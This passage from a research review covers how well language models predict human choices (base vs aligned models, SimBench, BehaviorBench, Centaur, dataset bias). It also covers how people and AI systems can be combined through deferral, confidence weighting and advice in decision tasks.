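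The third model has learned the judges' bias exactly. Among students who pass, it gives a 90% chance that the judges predict a pass for those in group A and 70% for those in group B. Among students who fail, the chances are 30% and 20%. The judges' more common answer is correct in all four cases, so counting matches can't distinguish this model from the first. Mean squared error can, because the third model's stated probabilities reduce it from 0.220 to 0.164. The fourth model uses something in the files that misleads the judges, and when it predicts that they will depart from the correct answer, it is right 69% of the time (110 out of 160).

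With many respondents per item, a researcher can correlate predicted error rates with observed ones instead. It is best to do this separately for items where "pass" is right and items where "fail" is right. People can only predict too few passes on the first group and too many on the second, so a model that predicted 50% for everything would get the direction of every error right. If the two groups were pooled, that model would seem to predict human bias.

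### Base models and aligned models

Most people who use a language model to imitate respondents use a chatbot, which starts as a base model trained only to continue text. Developers then train it to follow instructions and give answers that raters prefer, and researchers call the result an aligned model. Shapira and colleagues tested whether this further training makes a model better or worse at predicting human behaviour.

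One study compared open base models with their aligned versions, 120 pairs in all, on 10,050 human decisions in four families of games. In bargaining, players take turns proposing how to divide money that loses value each round. In persuasion, a buyer decides over 20 rounds whether to believe a seller who profits from every sale. In negotiation, a buyer and a seller exchange price offers, and either can walk away. The fourth family consists of two matrix games, each played for 10 rounds. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. In the Battle of the Sexes, two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes.

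The researchers gave each model the rules and the history of play, and recorded the probabilities it assigned to the possible next words, such as "accept" and "reject". They rescaled these to add up to 1 and correlated them with what people did. They left out a pair of models for a given family if either model put less than 80% of its probability on valid answers, or if both models' correlations with what people did were below 0.3. That left 235 comparisons in the multi-round games. They then did the same for two simpler kinds of task, matrix games played once and choices between two lotteries.

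| Task | Base model predicts better | Aligned model predicts better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| All multi-round games | 213 | 22 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models won by nearly ten to one in the multi-round games, but aligned models won by 4.1 to 1 in the one-shot games and 2.2 to 1 on the lotteries. Aligned models won in all 12 types of one-shot game.

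The prompt does not seem to explain the base models' advantage. Base models normally get plain text, while aligned models get the same text with chat markers around it. Base models still won 5.0 to 1 when both got plain text, and 5.3 to 1 when both got the chat format, which base models had never been trained on. Rewording the task also made little difference. Across ten wordings, including an instruction to predict what a human would do, base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons in bargaining and negotiation.

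Shapira and colleagues think that alignment teaches models how people ought to behave. Raters reward cooperative and fair answers, whereas players in a long game also bluff and retaliate. In theory, this kind of training changes the probability of each answer as follows:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / λ)

λ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. Suppose a base model correctly predicts that a player will cooperate 60% of the time and retaliate 40%, and raters give cooperation a reward 1 point higher than retaliation. With λ = 0.5, training raises the predicted probability of cooperation to 92% and lowers that of retaliation to 8%.

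In one-shot games, people have no history to react to, and textbook solutions describe their choices fairly well. Those choices had a correlation of 0.62 with the Nash equilibrium, the set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. Aligned models' predictions were also closer to that equilibrium than base models' (average correlations of 0.41 and 0.28). If alignment had simply damaged the models, the aligned ones should have done worse in one-shot games too.

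The best evidence for this account comes from the first round of the longer games, where aligned models were ahead in bargaining (61 to 32), negotiation (39 to 33) and persuasion (30 to 23). From the second round on, base models led by 82 to 4, 56 to 1 and 31 to 8. The games and the measure were the same, so a difference between datasets can't explain the switch.

The account combines two standards that can conflict. Raters may approve of cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the equilibrium of the one-shot game is to betray. The study measured neither what raters approve of nor the best play in the long games, so it can't show which standard the aligned models' errors lean towards. A bias-free label for each move, computed from an optimal player as in the button game, would help answer that question. The 235 comparisons also overlap heavily, because they reuse the same human decisions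 and closely related models. The direction of the result is secure for open models, but nobody can run this test on a closed model whose base version is unavailable.

### Models that expect people to be rational

In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked models from 2024 to predict what people chose in 9,831 choices between two gambles, taken from choices13k, a large online dataset. The task has a calculable standard, expected value, which is the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability. A 50% chance of $12 has an expected value of $6, so by this standard it beats a certain $5.

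When the models reasoned step by step, they predicted that people would nearly always choose the gamble with the higher expected value. GPT-4o's predictions correlated 0.94 with that rule, compared with 0.48 for people's choices. The reported squared errors imply that GPT-4o predicted that gamble in 97% of problems, while the human majority chose it in about 74%. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices instead, its predictions were less rational and closer to what humans did.

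GPT-4o's predictions still correlated 0.61 with human choice rates, but they were almost the same as a calculator's, so a correlation of this size requires very little knowledge of human error. Squared error is more informative. Even the model with the smallest squared error, Llama 3 70B answering without reasoning, typically missed the human choice rate by 34 percentage points. The published figures imply that answering "50%" to every problem would have missed by about 22 points.

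Expected value is a debatable answer key, because someone who prefers a certain $5 may dislike risk. But the finding doesn't depend on calling such choices mistakes, because the models predicted that people would follow expected value, and people often don't.

The result is compatible with the success of aligned models on lotteries. Shapira and colleagues compared aligned models with base models, and the better of two predictors can still overestimate people's rationality. They also read the models' probabilities directly, without any reasoning, whereas the extreme rationality appeared when models reasoned first.

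People make a similar mistake about each other: earlier research found that they infer others' preferences as if those others chose almost perfectly rationally. In the second part of the study, the models saw someone choose between sets of sweets, or of electric shocks, and inferred how much that person liked a particular item. With sweets, GPT-4o's inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with people's. A simulated person who is too rational can therefore seem human to a human judge, so asking people whether a simulation looks realistic is a poor substitute for checking it against recorded choices.

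Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave several families of models the experiments that economists use to document human biases. On tasks about preferences, larger and more advanced models answered more like people. On tasks about beliefs, such as judging how likely something is, they often gave the rational answer. A newer model may therefore be more human-like on a benchmark's preference tasks but less so on its belief tasks, for which bias-free labels are easiest to get.

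Models can also make better decisions than people while behaving unlike them. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with 360 people on three psychological tasks, and most of the models scored higher. In one task, players bet on whether a coin was in a red or a blue box, knowing how many of the ten boxes were of each colour. People bet cautiously when the boxes were split six to four and raised their bets as the odds improved. OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet around 90% whatever the odds.

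### SimBench, BehaviorBench and HumanStudy-Bench

SimBench is one of three broader tests of how well models simulate people. It combines 20 datasets, from opinion surveys to moral dilemmas, and models predict how a whole group's answers were split across the options. The best of the 45 models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, scored 40.8 out of 100. Ten scored below zero, which means their predictions were worse than assuming an even split. Models did best on stated opinions and worse on choices between gambles or in moral dilemmas. Letting them reason for longer didn't help.

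Hu and colleagues also compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where nearly everyone agreed. The benefit shrank steadily as people disagreed more, and tuning lowered the score once disagreement passed a threshold, about 76% to 24% for a question with two options. This agrees with Shapira and colleagues' account, in which training concentrates a model on the answers people approve of, and it no longer captures the rest. However, the way predictions were collected may explain part of the difference, because base models supplied word probabilities while tuned models stated percentages.

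*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) has results for newer models, including some released in July 2026. It scored 20 models on 12 tasks, mostly about economic games and personality questionnaires, and ranked them separately on individuals and on distributions. The table also shows how varied each model's answers were compared with people's (1 is ideal) and how far its average answer was from the human average, in human standard deviations.

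| Model | Rank on individuals | Rank on distributions | Spread relative to people | Distance from human average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 3 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 9 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 4 | 11 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Centaur | 18 | 2 | 0.93 | 0.38 |

The general models predict the typical answer fairly well, but their answers vary less than people's do. Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments, produces nearly the right variety of answers but is poor at predicting who gives which answer.

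Huang and colleagues set a limit on the distributional scores by resampling the human responses and measuring how far one sample typically falls from another. The best model's distance was on average 4.6 times as large, so models have plenty of room to improve. The researchers give no such limit for predictions about individuals. Claude Opus 5 was the most accurate at predicting one missing questionnaire answer from all the others, at 49%, but without a limit we can't tell whether that is poor or close to the best possible.

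Training on human responses helped more with modelling distributions than with modelling individuals. The researchers trained two open models on about 650,000 examples, and the models improved by 46% to 63% on distributions and by 4% to 12% on individuals.

In *HumanStudy-Bench*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) test whether simulated participants reproduce the findings of 12 classic studies. They ran ten models through the original procedures and analysed the answers with the original statistics. Several of the studies concern biases such as anchoring and framing, where bias-free answers would not depend on the cue. In these studies, the size of the effect measures how far answers depart from the bias-free ones, and a perfectly rational participant would fail the test because it would not reproduce the human bias.

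The benchmark has two scores. One asks whether people and models support the same conclusion. If h and m are the probabilities that the effect exists, given the human data and the model's data, then

agreement = hm + (1 − h)(1 − m)

With h = 0.99 and m = 0.2, agreement is about 0.21. The best average was 0.53, which Gemini 3 Flash reached when the researchers gave each simulated participant an age, gender and occupation.

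The other score compares effect sizes. It multiplies the correlation between human and simulated effects by a factor that penalises a wrong average or spread. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored highest, at 0.265. Chance also affected the original studies, so even a perfect replication with real people would average about 0.928, and the model reached 29% of that. Its effects had roughly the right scale (a factor of 0.90), but their correlation with the human effects was just 0.29, so they were a poor guide to which effects are strong in people and which are weak. That is a serious defect for someone using simulations to decide which of several interventions to try.

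Most of the closed models in this test were small, cheap versions, so the scores don't show what the strongest models can do. The evidence on whether larger models do better is mixed. On SimBench, they generally did. But in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026), which ran 30 tests on 12 models, GPT-4.1 came last with about 50 points, while the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini scored 61. Anyone planning a simulation should test candidate models on the kind of question they care about instead of picking the most capable one.

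### Centaur and its critics

Centaur is the best-known attempt to build a general model of human behaviour. Marcel Binz and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, on Psych-101, a collection of 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Centaur predicted people's choices better than the specialised models psychologists had built for each task, and its makers presented it as a candidate for a unified theory of cognition.

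Critics accept Centaur's predictions but dispute the theoretical claims made for it. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur leads towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition, and notes that its makers toned down their original claim when they published the work in *Nature*. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also questions the inference that a model that predicts people's choices shares the mechanisms behind them.

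Someone who needs only predictions needs them to hold up on new tasks, and the results for Centaur conflict. On SimBench, Centaur scored 8.5, compared with 16.6 for the ordinary instruction-tuned version of the same Llama model. On BehaviorBench, it beat nearly every general model at predicting the distribution of answers. The benchmarks' different ways of collecting answers may explain this. SimBench lets a tuned model state the percentages for a whole group, whereas BehaviorBench builds the distribution from predictions about one person at a time. A model that gives the most likely answer for each person then produces too little variety.

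*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) repeated Centaur's training with 14 smaller models, from 135 million to 14 billion parameters. Size did not limit how well they predicted Psych-101, but larger models did better on data from outside it. Testing only on held-out Psych-101 data would not have shown this advantage. The study also found that the models used different information for different tasks, which is evidence that they had not learned only shortcuts.

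### When a model learns how the data were collected

A model can also fit human responses well because it has learned something about the experiment. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (Thomas, Straub and colleagues, 2024) found this with choices13k, the collection of gambles that Liu, Geng and colleagues also used. Other researchers had trained neural networks on choices13k and reported a model of risky choice that outperformed every theory proposed by people.

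Thomas and colleagues trained networks on choices13k, whose participants were online workers, and on a smaller dataset from Israeli university laboratories. They tested each network on both datasets. The table gives the root mean squared error in predicting the share of people who choose a gamble.

| Network | Laboratory test data | Online test data |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on laboratory data | 7 points | 17 points |
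| Trained on online data | 14 points | 11 points |
| Trained on laboratory data, with noise added | 12 points | 12 points |

Each network did much better on new problems from its own source. The online dataset has over 13,000 problems and the laboratory dataset only 150, so lack of data can't explain why the online network did badly on the laboratory problems. The two groups of participants must have behaved differently.

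Some choice problems have an undisputed right answer. A 90% chance of $10 is better than an 80% chance of $10 for anyone who likes money, however they feel about risk. Economists say the first gamble stochastically dominates the second. On nearly all such problems, people in the laboratory chose the better gamble 84% to 100% of the time. Online, the range was 62% to 97%.

The researchers suspected that the online answers contained more noise, so they added some to the laboratory network. In their model, about 28% of online workers guess at random. The rest choose as the laboratory network predicts, but less decisively, with the log odds multiplied by 0.62. If the network predicts that 95% of people will choose a gamble, the weaker preference lowers this to 86%, and the guessers bring it down to

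0.72 × 86% + 0.28 × 50% = 76%

These two adjustments closed more than half the gap in squared error between the laboratory network and those trained on online data. The online networks had therefore probably learned, as part of "human choice", how often online workers answer carelessly.

The fit doesn't prove that 28% of workers were guessing. Both datasets record only the share of people who chose each gamble, so they don't show whether a few people always guessed or many sometimes did. The groups also differed in pay, nationality and the number of rounds they played, and students in laboratories don't always pay attention either. The online data may even be more useful to a company that wants to predict what hurried people will click on.

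Careless answers can't easily explain the rationality finding. Random guessing pulls every choice rate towards 50% but seldom changes which gamble most people prefer, and in about a quarter of the problems the majority preferred the one with the lower expected value. Guessing does distort how far people appear to depart from maximising expected value, so a researcher who fits a model to human responses should include some items with an obvious right answer, avoid using those items to decide whom to exclude, and check whether the error rate on them is believable for the population of interest.

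### When to reproduce human error

A model needs to reproduce human errors when the outcome depends on what other people will do. In the Beauty Contest game, every player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If all the players were perfectly rational and knew it, they would all pick 0. Real players pick higher numbers. If their average is 36, the winning number is 24, and a model that picks 0 loses. The best models in BehaviorBench won only 17% of their sessions against recorded human players.

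The same applies to planning. Suppose a government wants to know how many workers will leave a poor default pension plan. A model that is too rational will predict that most will switch, and the government may decide that the default hardly matters. For this reason, Liu, Geng and colleagues warn against basing policy on simulated choices. They compare the models to the perfectly rational consumer of early economics.

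A model that reproduces people's errors does harm when someone uses its forecast of their decisions as the decision. A faithful copy of the school judges would be useful for finding which files mislead them. But if the school used that copy to choose students for an advanced course, it would turn away 90 of group B's passing students and only 30 of group A's. Prejudice is the clearest case, because a model must represent employers' prejudice to predict where they will discriminate, but a model that screens applicants must not act on it.

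People can also misuse accurate models of human error. A shop that can predict which price displays confuse customers may fix those displays or exploit the confusion. No benchmark can prevent such misuse, because the bias-free label is the same in both cases.

Simulated respondents pose a further risk to the groups they imitate worst. On questions chosen because groups answer them differently, the best models on SimBench lost about 10 points when imitating people with a given level of religious practice, but only about 1 point when imitating people of a given gender. Hu and colleagues caution that replacing real participants can deprive marginalised communities of the chance to influence decisions about them.

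Liu, Geng and colleagues recommend training separate models, one to behave as people expect and one to behave as people do. The scores so far support this. Centaur ranked second on distributions in BehaviorBench but answered only 38% of the benchmark's economics contest questions correctly, while the best general models answered about 96%. An organisation that uses both kinds of model should make sure nobody mistakes the behavioural model's output for advice. Before relying on that model for a new population, it should also ask real members of that population a sample of the questions and score the departures separately.

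## Helping people decide with AI: using both labels together

In many decisions, a person and an AI each reach an answer, and someone has to combine them. Researchers use the term complementarity when the pair does better than either would alone. Accuracy scores can't show whether complementarity is possible, because it depends on whether the person and the AI make mistakes on the same items. Checking for this overlap requires both labels for each item. The human response shows where the person and the AI differ, and the bias-free label shows which of them was right.

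### The most a team could gain

Suppose the school gets an AI that predicts 800 of the 1,000 exam results correctly, compared with the judges' 780. Imagine a perfect chooser who sees both predictions for every student and picks the right one whenever there is one. The chooser fails only when the judge and the AI are both wrong, so

highest team accuracy = 1 − share of items that both get wrong

| How the errors overlap | Both right | Only the AI right | Only the judges right | Both wrong | Perfect chooser |
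|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the AI's errors are also the judges' | 780 | 20 | 0 | 200 | 80% |
| The errors are independent | 624 | 176 | 156 | 44 | 95.6% |
| The errors never coincide | 580 | 220 | 200 | 0 | 100% |

The judges score 78% and the AI 80% in every row, but the most they could gain by working together ranges from 0 to 20 points.

No real chooser is perfect. On pass-or-fail predictions, the choice matters only when the judge and the AI disagree, and then exactly one is right. If their errors are independent, they disagree about 332 students, and the AI is right about 176 of those. Choosing by coin toss would give 79% accuracy, and always following the AI gives 80%. To do better than the AI alone, the chooser has to pick correctly in more than 53% of the disagreements.

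An AI that accurately predicts the judges' responses also reproduces their mistakes, so it is useless as a second opinion. It can still help predict when the judges need one.

### Learning to defer

One way to build a chooser is to decide in advance who should handle each item. Researchers call this learning to defer, and with a dual-label benchmark it takes four steps.

1. For each item, record whether the person was right and whether the AI was right.
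2. Train a model to estimate, from the item's features, how likely each of them is to be right.
3. Send each new item to whoever is more likely to be right, allowing for the cost of the person's time.
4. Test the arrangement against the bias-free labels on items that played no part in the training.

Say half the student files contain long comments from teachers. The judges are right about 90% of these files and the AI about 70%. On the other half, the judges are right on 66% and the AI on 90%. Their overall scores are still 78% and 80%, but sending the commented files to the judges and the rest to the AI gets 90% right. The router can't reach the perfect chooser's score because it chooses by which partner does better on each kind of file, not by who is right about a particular student.

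Many organisations have no right answers on record, only the results of what they did. A lender knows what it earned at the interest rate it offered, but not what it would have earned at another rate. Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*, extend deferral to such records. For a past case in which a person took action a and got result r, their method calculates

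value = d(r − C) + (1 − d) × (π(a) / π₀(a)) × r

Here d is the router's probability of asking a person, C is the cost of asking, π(a) is the probability that the AI would take the same action, and π₀(a) is the probability that people took it in similar cases. If people chose an action in a quarter of similar cases and the AI would always choose it, the result counts four times, because it also stands for the three in four cases where people did something else. Training adjusts the router and the AI to make the total as high as possible.

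The weighting works only if the records include everything that influenced both the decision and its result, and if people took each action at least some of the time in every kind of case. The bail example fails both conditions, because the judge acted on something missing from the files and never released defendants who had no family in court.

The researchers tested the method on sentences from biomedical journals that five crowdworkers had labelled. A correct label earned 1 point, and asking a person subtracted between 0 and 0.5 points. The published totals imply about 300 test sentences.

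| Cost of asking a person | People only | AI only | Router and AI trained one after the other | Router and AI trained together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250.3 | 231.2 | 231.5 | 250.3 |
| 0.05 | 235.3 | 231.2 | 231.3 | 237.5 |
| 0.1 | 220.3 | 231.2 | 231.0 | 239.7 |
| 0.3 | 160.3 | 231.2 | 231.2 | 230.3 |

Training the two together helps because the AI can concentrate on the sentences that people don't handle well. The team clearly beat both the AI alone and people alone only when the cost of asking a person was 0.1. At a cost of zero, it did no better than people alone, so the benefit here was lower cost rather than higher accuracy. Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues used a cost of 0.05 for their main comparison, and say they chose it because it produces complementarity. Even there, the team's lead over people alone was small compared with the margin of error.

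The same method can also choose between several people with different strengths, provided the data identify who gave each answer.

### Combining answers by confidence

A formula can combine the person's answer with the AI's, giving more weight to the more confident answer, whereas deferral discards one of them. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* with 1,200 photographs of 16 kinds of object, each distorted to four degrees. They collected 28,997 answers from 145 people, who also rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image classifiers labelled the same pictures and gave a probability for every kind of object.

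A statistical model learned from pictures with known labels how reliable each partner was at each level of confidence, and how closely their confidence was correlated. It then calculated the most probable label for each new picture. The table gives the average accuracy of a person paired with a classifier.

| What the model used | Least distorted pictures | Most distorted pictures |
|---|---|---|
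| Answers only | 89.5% | 63.6% |
| Answers and human confidence | 90.3% | 68.6% |
| Answers and machine confidence | 92.5% | 70.7% |
| Answers and both kinds of confidence | 92.7% | 72.2% |
| All of these, with a correction for typical mistakes | 93.3% | 74.8% |

The correction in the last row requires both labels. If people often call a bear a dog, for instance, the model learns to give the answer "dog" less weight.

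In the theory behind the model, combining two equally skilled partners whose scores have a correlation of ρ multiplies the strength of the evidence by √(2 / (1 + ρ)), so a partner adds more when the correlation is lower. Two people had a correlation of about 0.7, so adding a second person makes the evidence 8% stronger. A person and a machine had a correlation of about 0.4, so adding a machine makes the evidence 20% stronger.

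This advantage can disappear if one partner is much weaker. A person paired with AlexNet, the weakest classifier, did not always beat a pair of people. Steyvers and colleagues set a stricter test for complementarity, in which a mixed pair has to beat both a pair of people and a pair of machines. A mixed pair that passes will normally beat each of its own members too, because two people or two machines of equal skill are normally at least as accurate together as one alone.

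In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025) replaced the statistical model with a simpler formula. It counts each partner's confidence as positive for one option and negative for the other, then multiplies it by a weight learned from items with known answers. Suppose both weights are 2, a judge predicts a pass with confidence 0.2, and the AI predicts a fail with confidence 0.8. The weighted confidences sum to 0.4 − 1.6 = −1.2, which corresponds to a 23% chance of a pass.

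They applied the formula to 100 pairs of neuroscience abstracts, in which neuroscientists and three Llama 2 language models had to tell the real findings from altered ones. The models were slightly more accurate than the experts, but adding an expert improved every combination of models. When they left confidence out of the formula, adding an expert no longer helped reliably. In the photograph task, leaving it out did no harm because the image classifiers were nearly always highly confident.

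The researchers avoided the strongest models because people can add little to a model that far outperforms them. Current models are much stronger than Llama 2, so the experts would probably contribute less today.

### Choosing examples that look similar to people

An AI can also help by showing people similar cases instead of giving an answer. Someone reading a chest X-ray might see the most similar healthy X-ray and the most similar one with pneumonia, then decide which of the two their X-ray resembles more. Ordinary classifiers are bad at picking these examples because images they treat as similar can look quite different to people.

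In *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier on two kinds of data at once. One was the correct class of each image. The other was human judgments that image x looks more like image n than like image f. Training minimises

λ × classification error + (1 − λ) × sum of max(d(x, n) − d(x, f) + 1, 0)

where d is the distance between two images inside the model. The second part is zero once n is closer to x than f is by at least 1. If n is at distance 2 and f at distance 5, there is no penalty, but if n is at 3 and f at 2.5, the penalty is 1.5. The researchers set λ to 0.5. In one version, they dropped the human judgments that put an image from the wrong class closer, so the bias-free labels determined which human responses to learn from.

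With examples from this model, people without medical training classified 79.1% of the X-rays correctly, which was 15.3% higher than with examples from an ordinary classifier. For telling butterflies from moths, the gain was 34.8% over the ordinary classifier's examples and 17.8% over random examples, so the ordinary classifier's examples were worse than random ones.

In tests with a simulated person, the method barely helped when that person judged similarity only by features unrelated to the answer. Accuracy was 75.9%, compared with 75.3% for the ordinary classifier. When the person's sense of similarity matched the task perfectly, accuracy rose to 100%, compared with the ordinary classifier's 92.9%.

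Anyone who knows what looks similar to people can also steer their decisions. When the model showed the closest example from the class it had predicted and the most distant example from the other class, the simulated person was 100% accurate in every test. The classifier in that simulation was always right, but the same selection would lead people to repeat a real classifier's mistakes. Liu, Tian and colleagues used it only as a test and warn that it may be unethical in practice.

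### Advice changes the answers

Deferral and confidence formulas use answers that people give on their own. People who see the AI's answer before deciding may answer differently, and records of unaided answers don't show how.

In the school example with independent errors, the AI could correct the judges about 176 students and mislead them about 156. If the judges adopt the AI's answer in half of all disagreements, whoever is right, they gain 88 correct predictions and lose 78, ending at 79% accuracy. If they accept 80% of the good corrections and 20% of the bad ones, they end at 89%. Both outcomes are possible with the same unaided predictions, advice and exam results.

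To tell them apart, a benchmark needs the first answer, the advice, the final answer and the bias-free label for each decision. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2021), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, published such data from over 1,100 crowdworkers, whereas studies with scripted respondents must assume a rule for accepting advice. In four tasks of 32 items each, participants dated paintings, identified American cities, spotted sarcasm in forum posts, or guessed whether someone earned at least $50,000. They marked an answer on a slider, saw the advice on the same slider, and could then move their mark.

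All participants received the same advice, apart from small random shifts, but half were told it came from an AI and half were told it came from people.

| Task | Accuracy before advice | Gain from "human" advice | Gain from "AI" advice | Accuracy of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 65.7% | +7.1 points | +11.8 points | 76.6% |
| Cities | 72.5% | +3.7 points | +6.2 points | 80.5% |
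| Sarcasm | 73.1% | +3.3 points | +3.3 points | 78.9% |
| Income | 70.5% | +2.4 points | +3.5 points | 73.4% |

People made more use of the source they thought was better at the task. Most expected an AI to be better at everything except sarcasm, where 80% favoured humans. The label affected whether people moved their mark at all, which they did about 34% to 55% of the time. Once they moved it, they used both kinds of advice in much the same way. The usual measure of how far they moved is

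weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Someone who moves from 30 to 55 after seeing advice of 80 has a weight of 0.5.

The advice in this study was the average answer of about 50 earlier respondents, not the output of an AI. It therefore kept the errors that people share and was least useful on the items where participants most needed help. The data are good evidence of how people react to advice, but weaker evidence of how much a real AI would help.

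### Adjusting the advice to the person

People don't necessarily make the best use of an accurate confidence figure. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) used the same four tasks to train a two-part model of people's reactions, which predicts whether someone will change their answer and by how much. They then searched for the way of displaying the AI's confidence that would make the final answers most accurate. They changed the displayed figure with the formula Epping and colleagues used to recalibrate people's stated probabilities, adjusting its two settings, α and β. With both set to 1, a real confidence of 60% appears as 80%. In tests with hundreds of new participants, overstating the AI's confidence improved their final answers.

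The researchers acknowledge that this can mislead users and say it isn't suitable for practical use. It may also stop working once people notice that "80%" advice is right only 60% of the time. A safer use of the same data would be to find the items on which people wrongly ignore advice and show them more evidence there.

Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, used the painting and sarcasm data to combine deferral with advice. Their system uses the person's confidence in their first answer, the AI's confidence, and whether their answers agree. It then either gives the AI's answer or shows the person some version of the advice and asks again. The table gives results when there is no penalty for asking again.

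| Policy | Paintings: accuracy | Paintings: asked again | Sarcasm: accuracy | Sarcasm: asked again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always ask, with unchanged advice | 76.8% | 100% | 72.2% | 100% |
| Always ask, with adjusted confidence | 77.6% | 100% | 73.3% | 100% |
| Never ask and use the AI's answer | 77.7% | 0% | 77.6% | 0% |
| Neural network decides when and how to ask | 77.7% | 4.3% | 80.6% | 9.9% |

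For sarcasm, asking again in a tenth of cases worked better than always asking or never asking, but for paintings it added nothing. However, all the reactions came from a simulator fitted to the earlier data, and the system may have exploited quirks of the simulator that real people don't share. Finding out whether it did would require a test with new participants.

### Checking an AI's suggestions

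Many jobs now consist of reviewing AI output. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The figures supposedly came from an AI, but the researchers had written them by hand and planted errors in some. Experts had already determined the right answers. Each person saw ten tables. Only the last seven counted, and four of those had a wrong suggestion.

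The researchers randomly varied three things. Some people had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, while others only had to reject it. The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong. Half the participants could win a small bonus for being among the most accurate 10%.

Having to type in a figure made people reject fewer suggestions. They let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures, and their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others. This difference disappeared after the researchers controlled for other factors. A researcher who counted only the missed errors would have concluded that the extra work did harm, although it didn't make people less accurate overall. Neither the first three suggestions nor the bonus had a clear effect.

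People's attitudes to AI mattered more. Participants who had been sceptical of AI in an earlier survey caught more errors and were more accurate, though they also rejected more correct figures. Beck and colleagues recommend measuring such attitudes, but scepticism may have improved accuracy only because more than half of the suggestions were wrong. For example, a sceptic might reject 80% of wrong suggestions and 30% of right ones, while a more trusting person rejects 65% and 15%. If four in seven suggestions are wrong, the sceptic judges 76% of them correctly and the trusting person 74%. If only one in ten is wrong, the sceptic judges 71% correctly and the trusting person 83%.

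The kind of error mattered too. People caught 82% of misspelt figures and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. Everyone in the experiment saw suggestions, so the results can't show whether people would have done better without them.

### A trial with court cases

A default judgment is a ruling for the plaintiff in a case the defendant never answered. In debt cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles, defendants respond only 6% of the time, so court staff have to check the plaintiff's papers themselves, spending about four minutes on each case. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that checks seven legal requirements and quotes the evidence for each recommendation.

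They recruited 66 law students, trained them for 80 minutes, and randomly assigned them to review cases with or without the assistant. Students had up to ten minutes per case. The researchers used the majority view of three trained research assistants, who had followed detailed guidelines, as the right answer. The last column of the table, calculated from the number of defects, shows how accurate a person would be if they accepted every case.

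| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant | Accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% | 84% |
| Balance of the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% | 91% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% | 97% |
| Agreement to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% | 100% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
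| Request matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% | 91% |
| Average | 88.4% | 92.7% | 93.7% | 93.8% |

The assistant made students 5.3 points more accurate and 26% faster per requirement, and both differences were statistically significant. Accepting everything would have been as accurate as the students who used the assistant, because few cases had any given defect, but it would have missed every defect. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of this task.

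The published rates imply that students alone found 67 of 89 defects and raised about 144 false alarms, while students with the assistant found 75 and raised about 76. The assistant therefore helped mainly by preventing unjustified rejections. Most of the extra defects found were requests for more money than the complaint had asked for. Students alone found 11 of these 18 defects, and students with the assistant found 17.

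Students who had the assistant's help sometimes accepted wrong recommendations where unaided students were right, but they caught most of the assistant's mistakes. Their one-point lead over the assistant alone was not statistically significant. Label errors could also explain a difference that small, since two research assistants working independently disagreed on up to 12% of cases for some requirements.

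The benefit could be larger or smaller in court. Staff have less time than the students had, but far more experience. They also seem to start with the opposite bias. In a sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none, although six had defects that should have prevented a judgment. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study with the court.

### How often teams beat their better member

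*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2023) points out that in many studies, people were more accurate with AI help mainly because the AI was more accurate than they were. Those people could have done as well by always following the AI. A stricter test is whether the person and the AI together are also more accurate than the AI alone.

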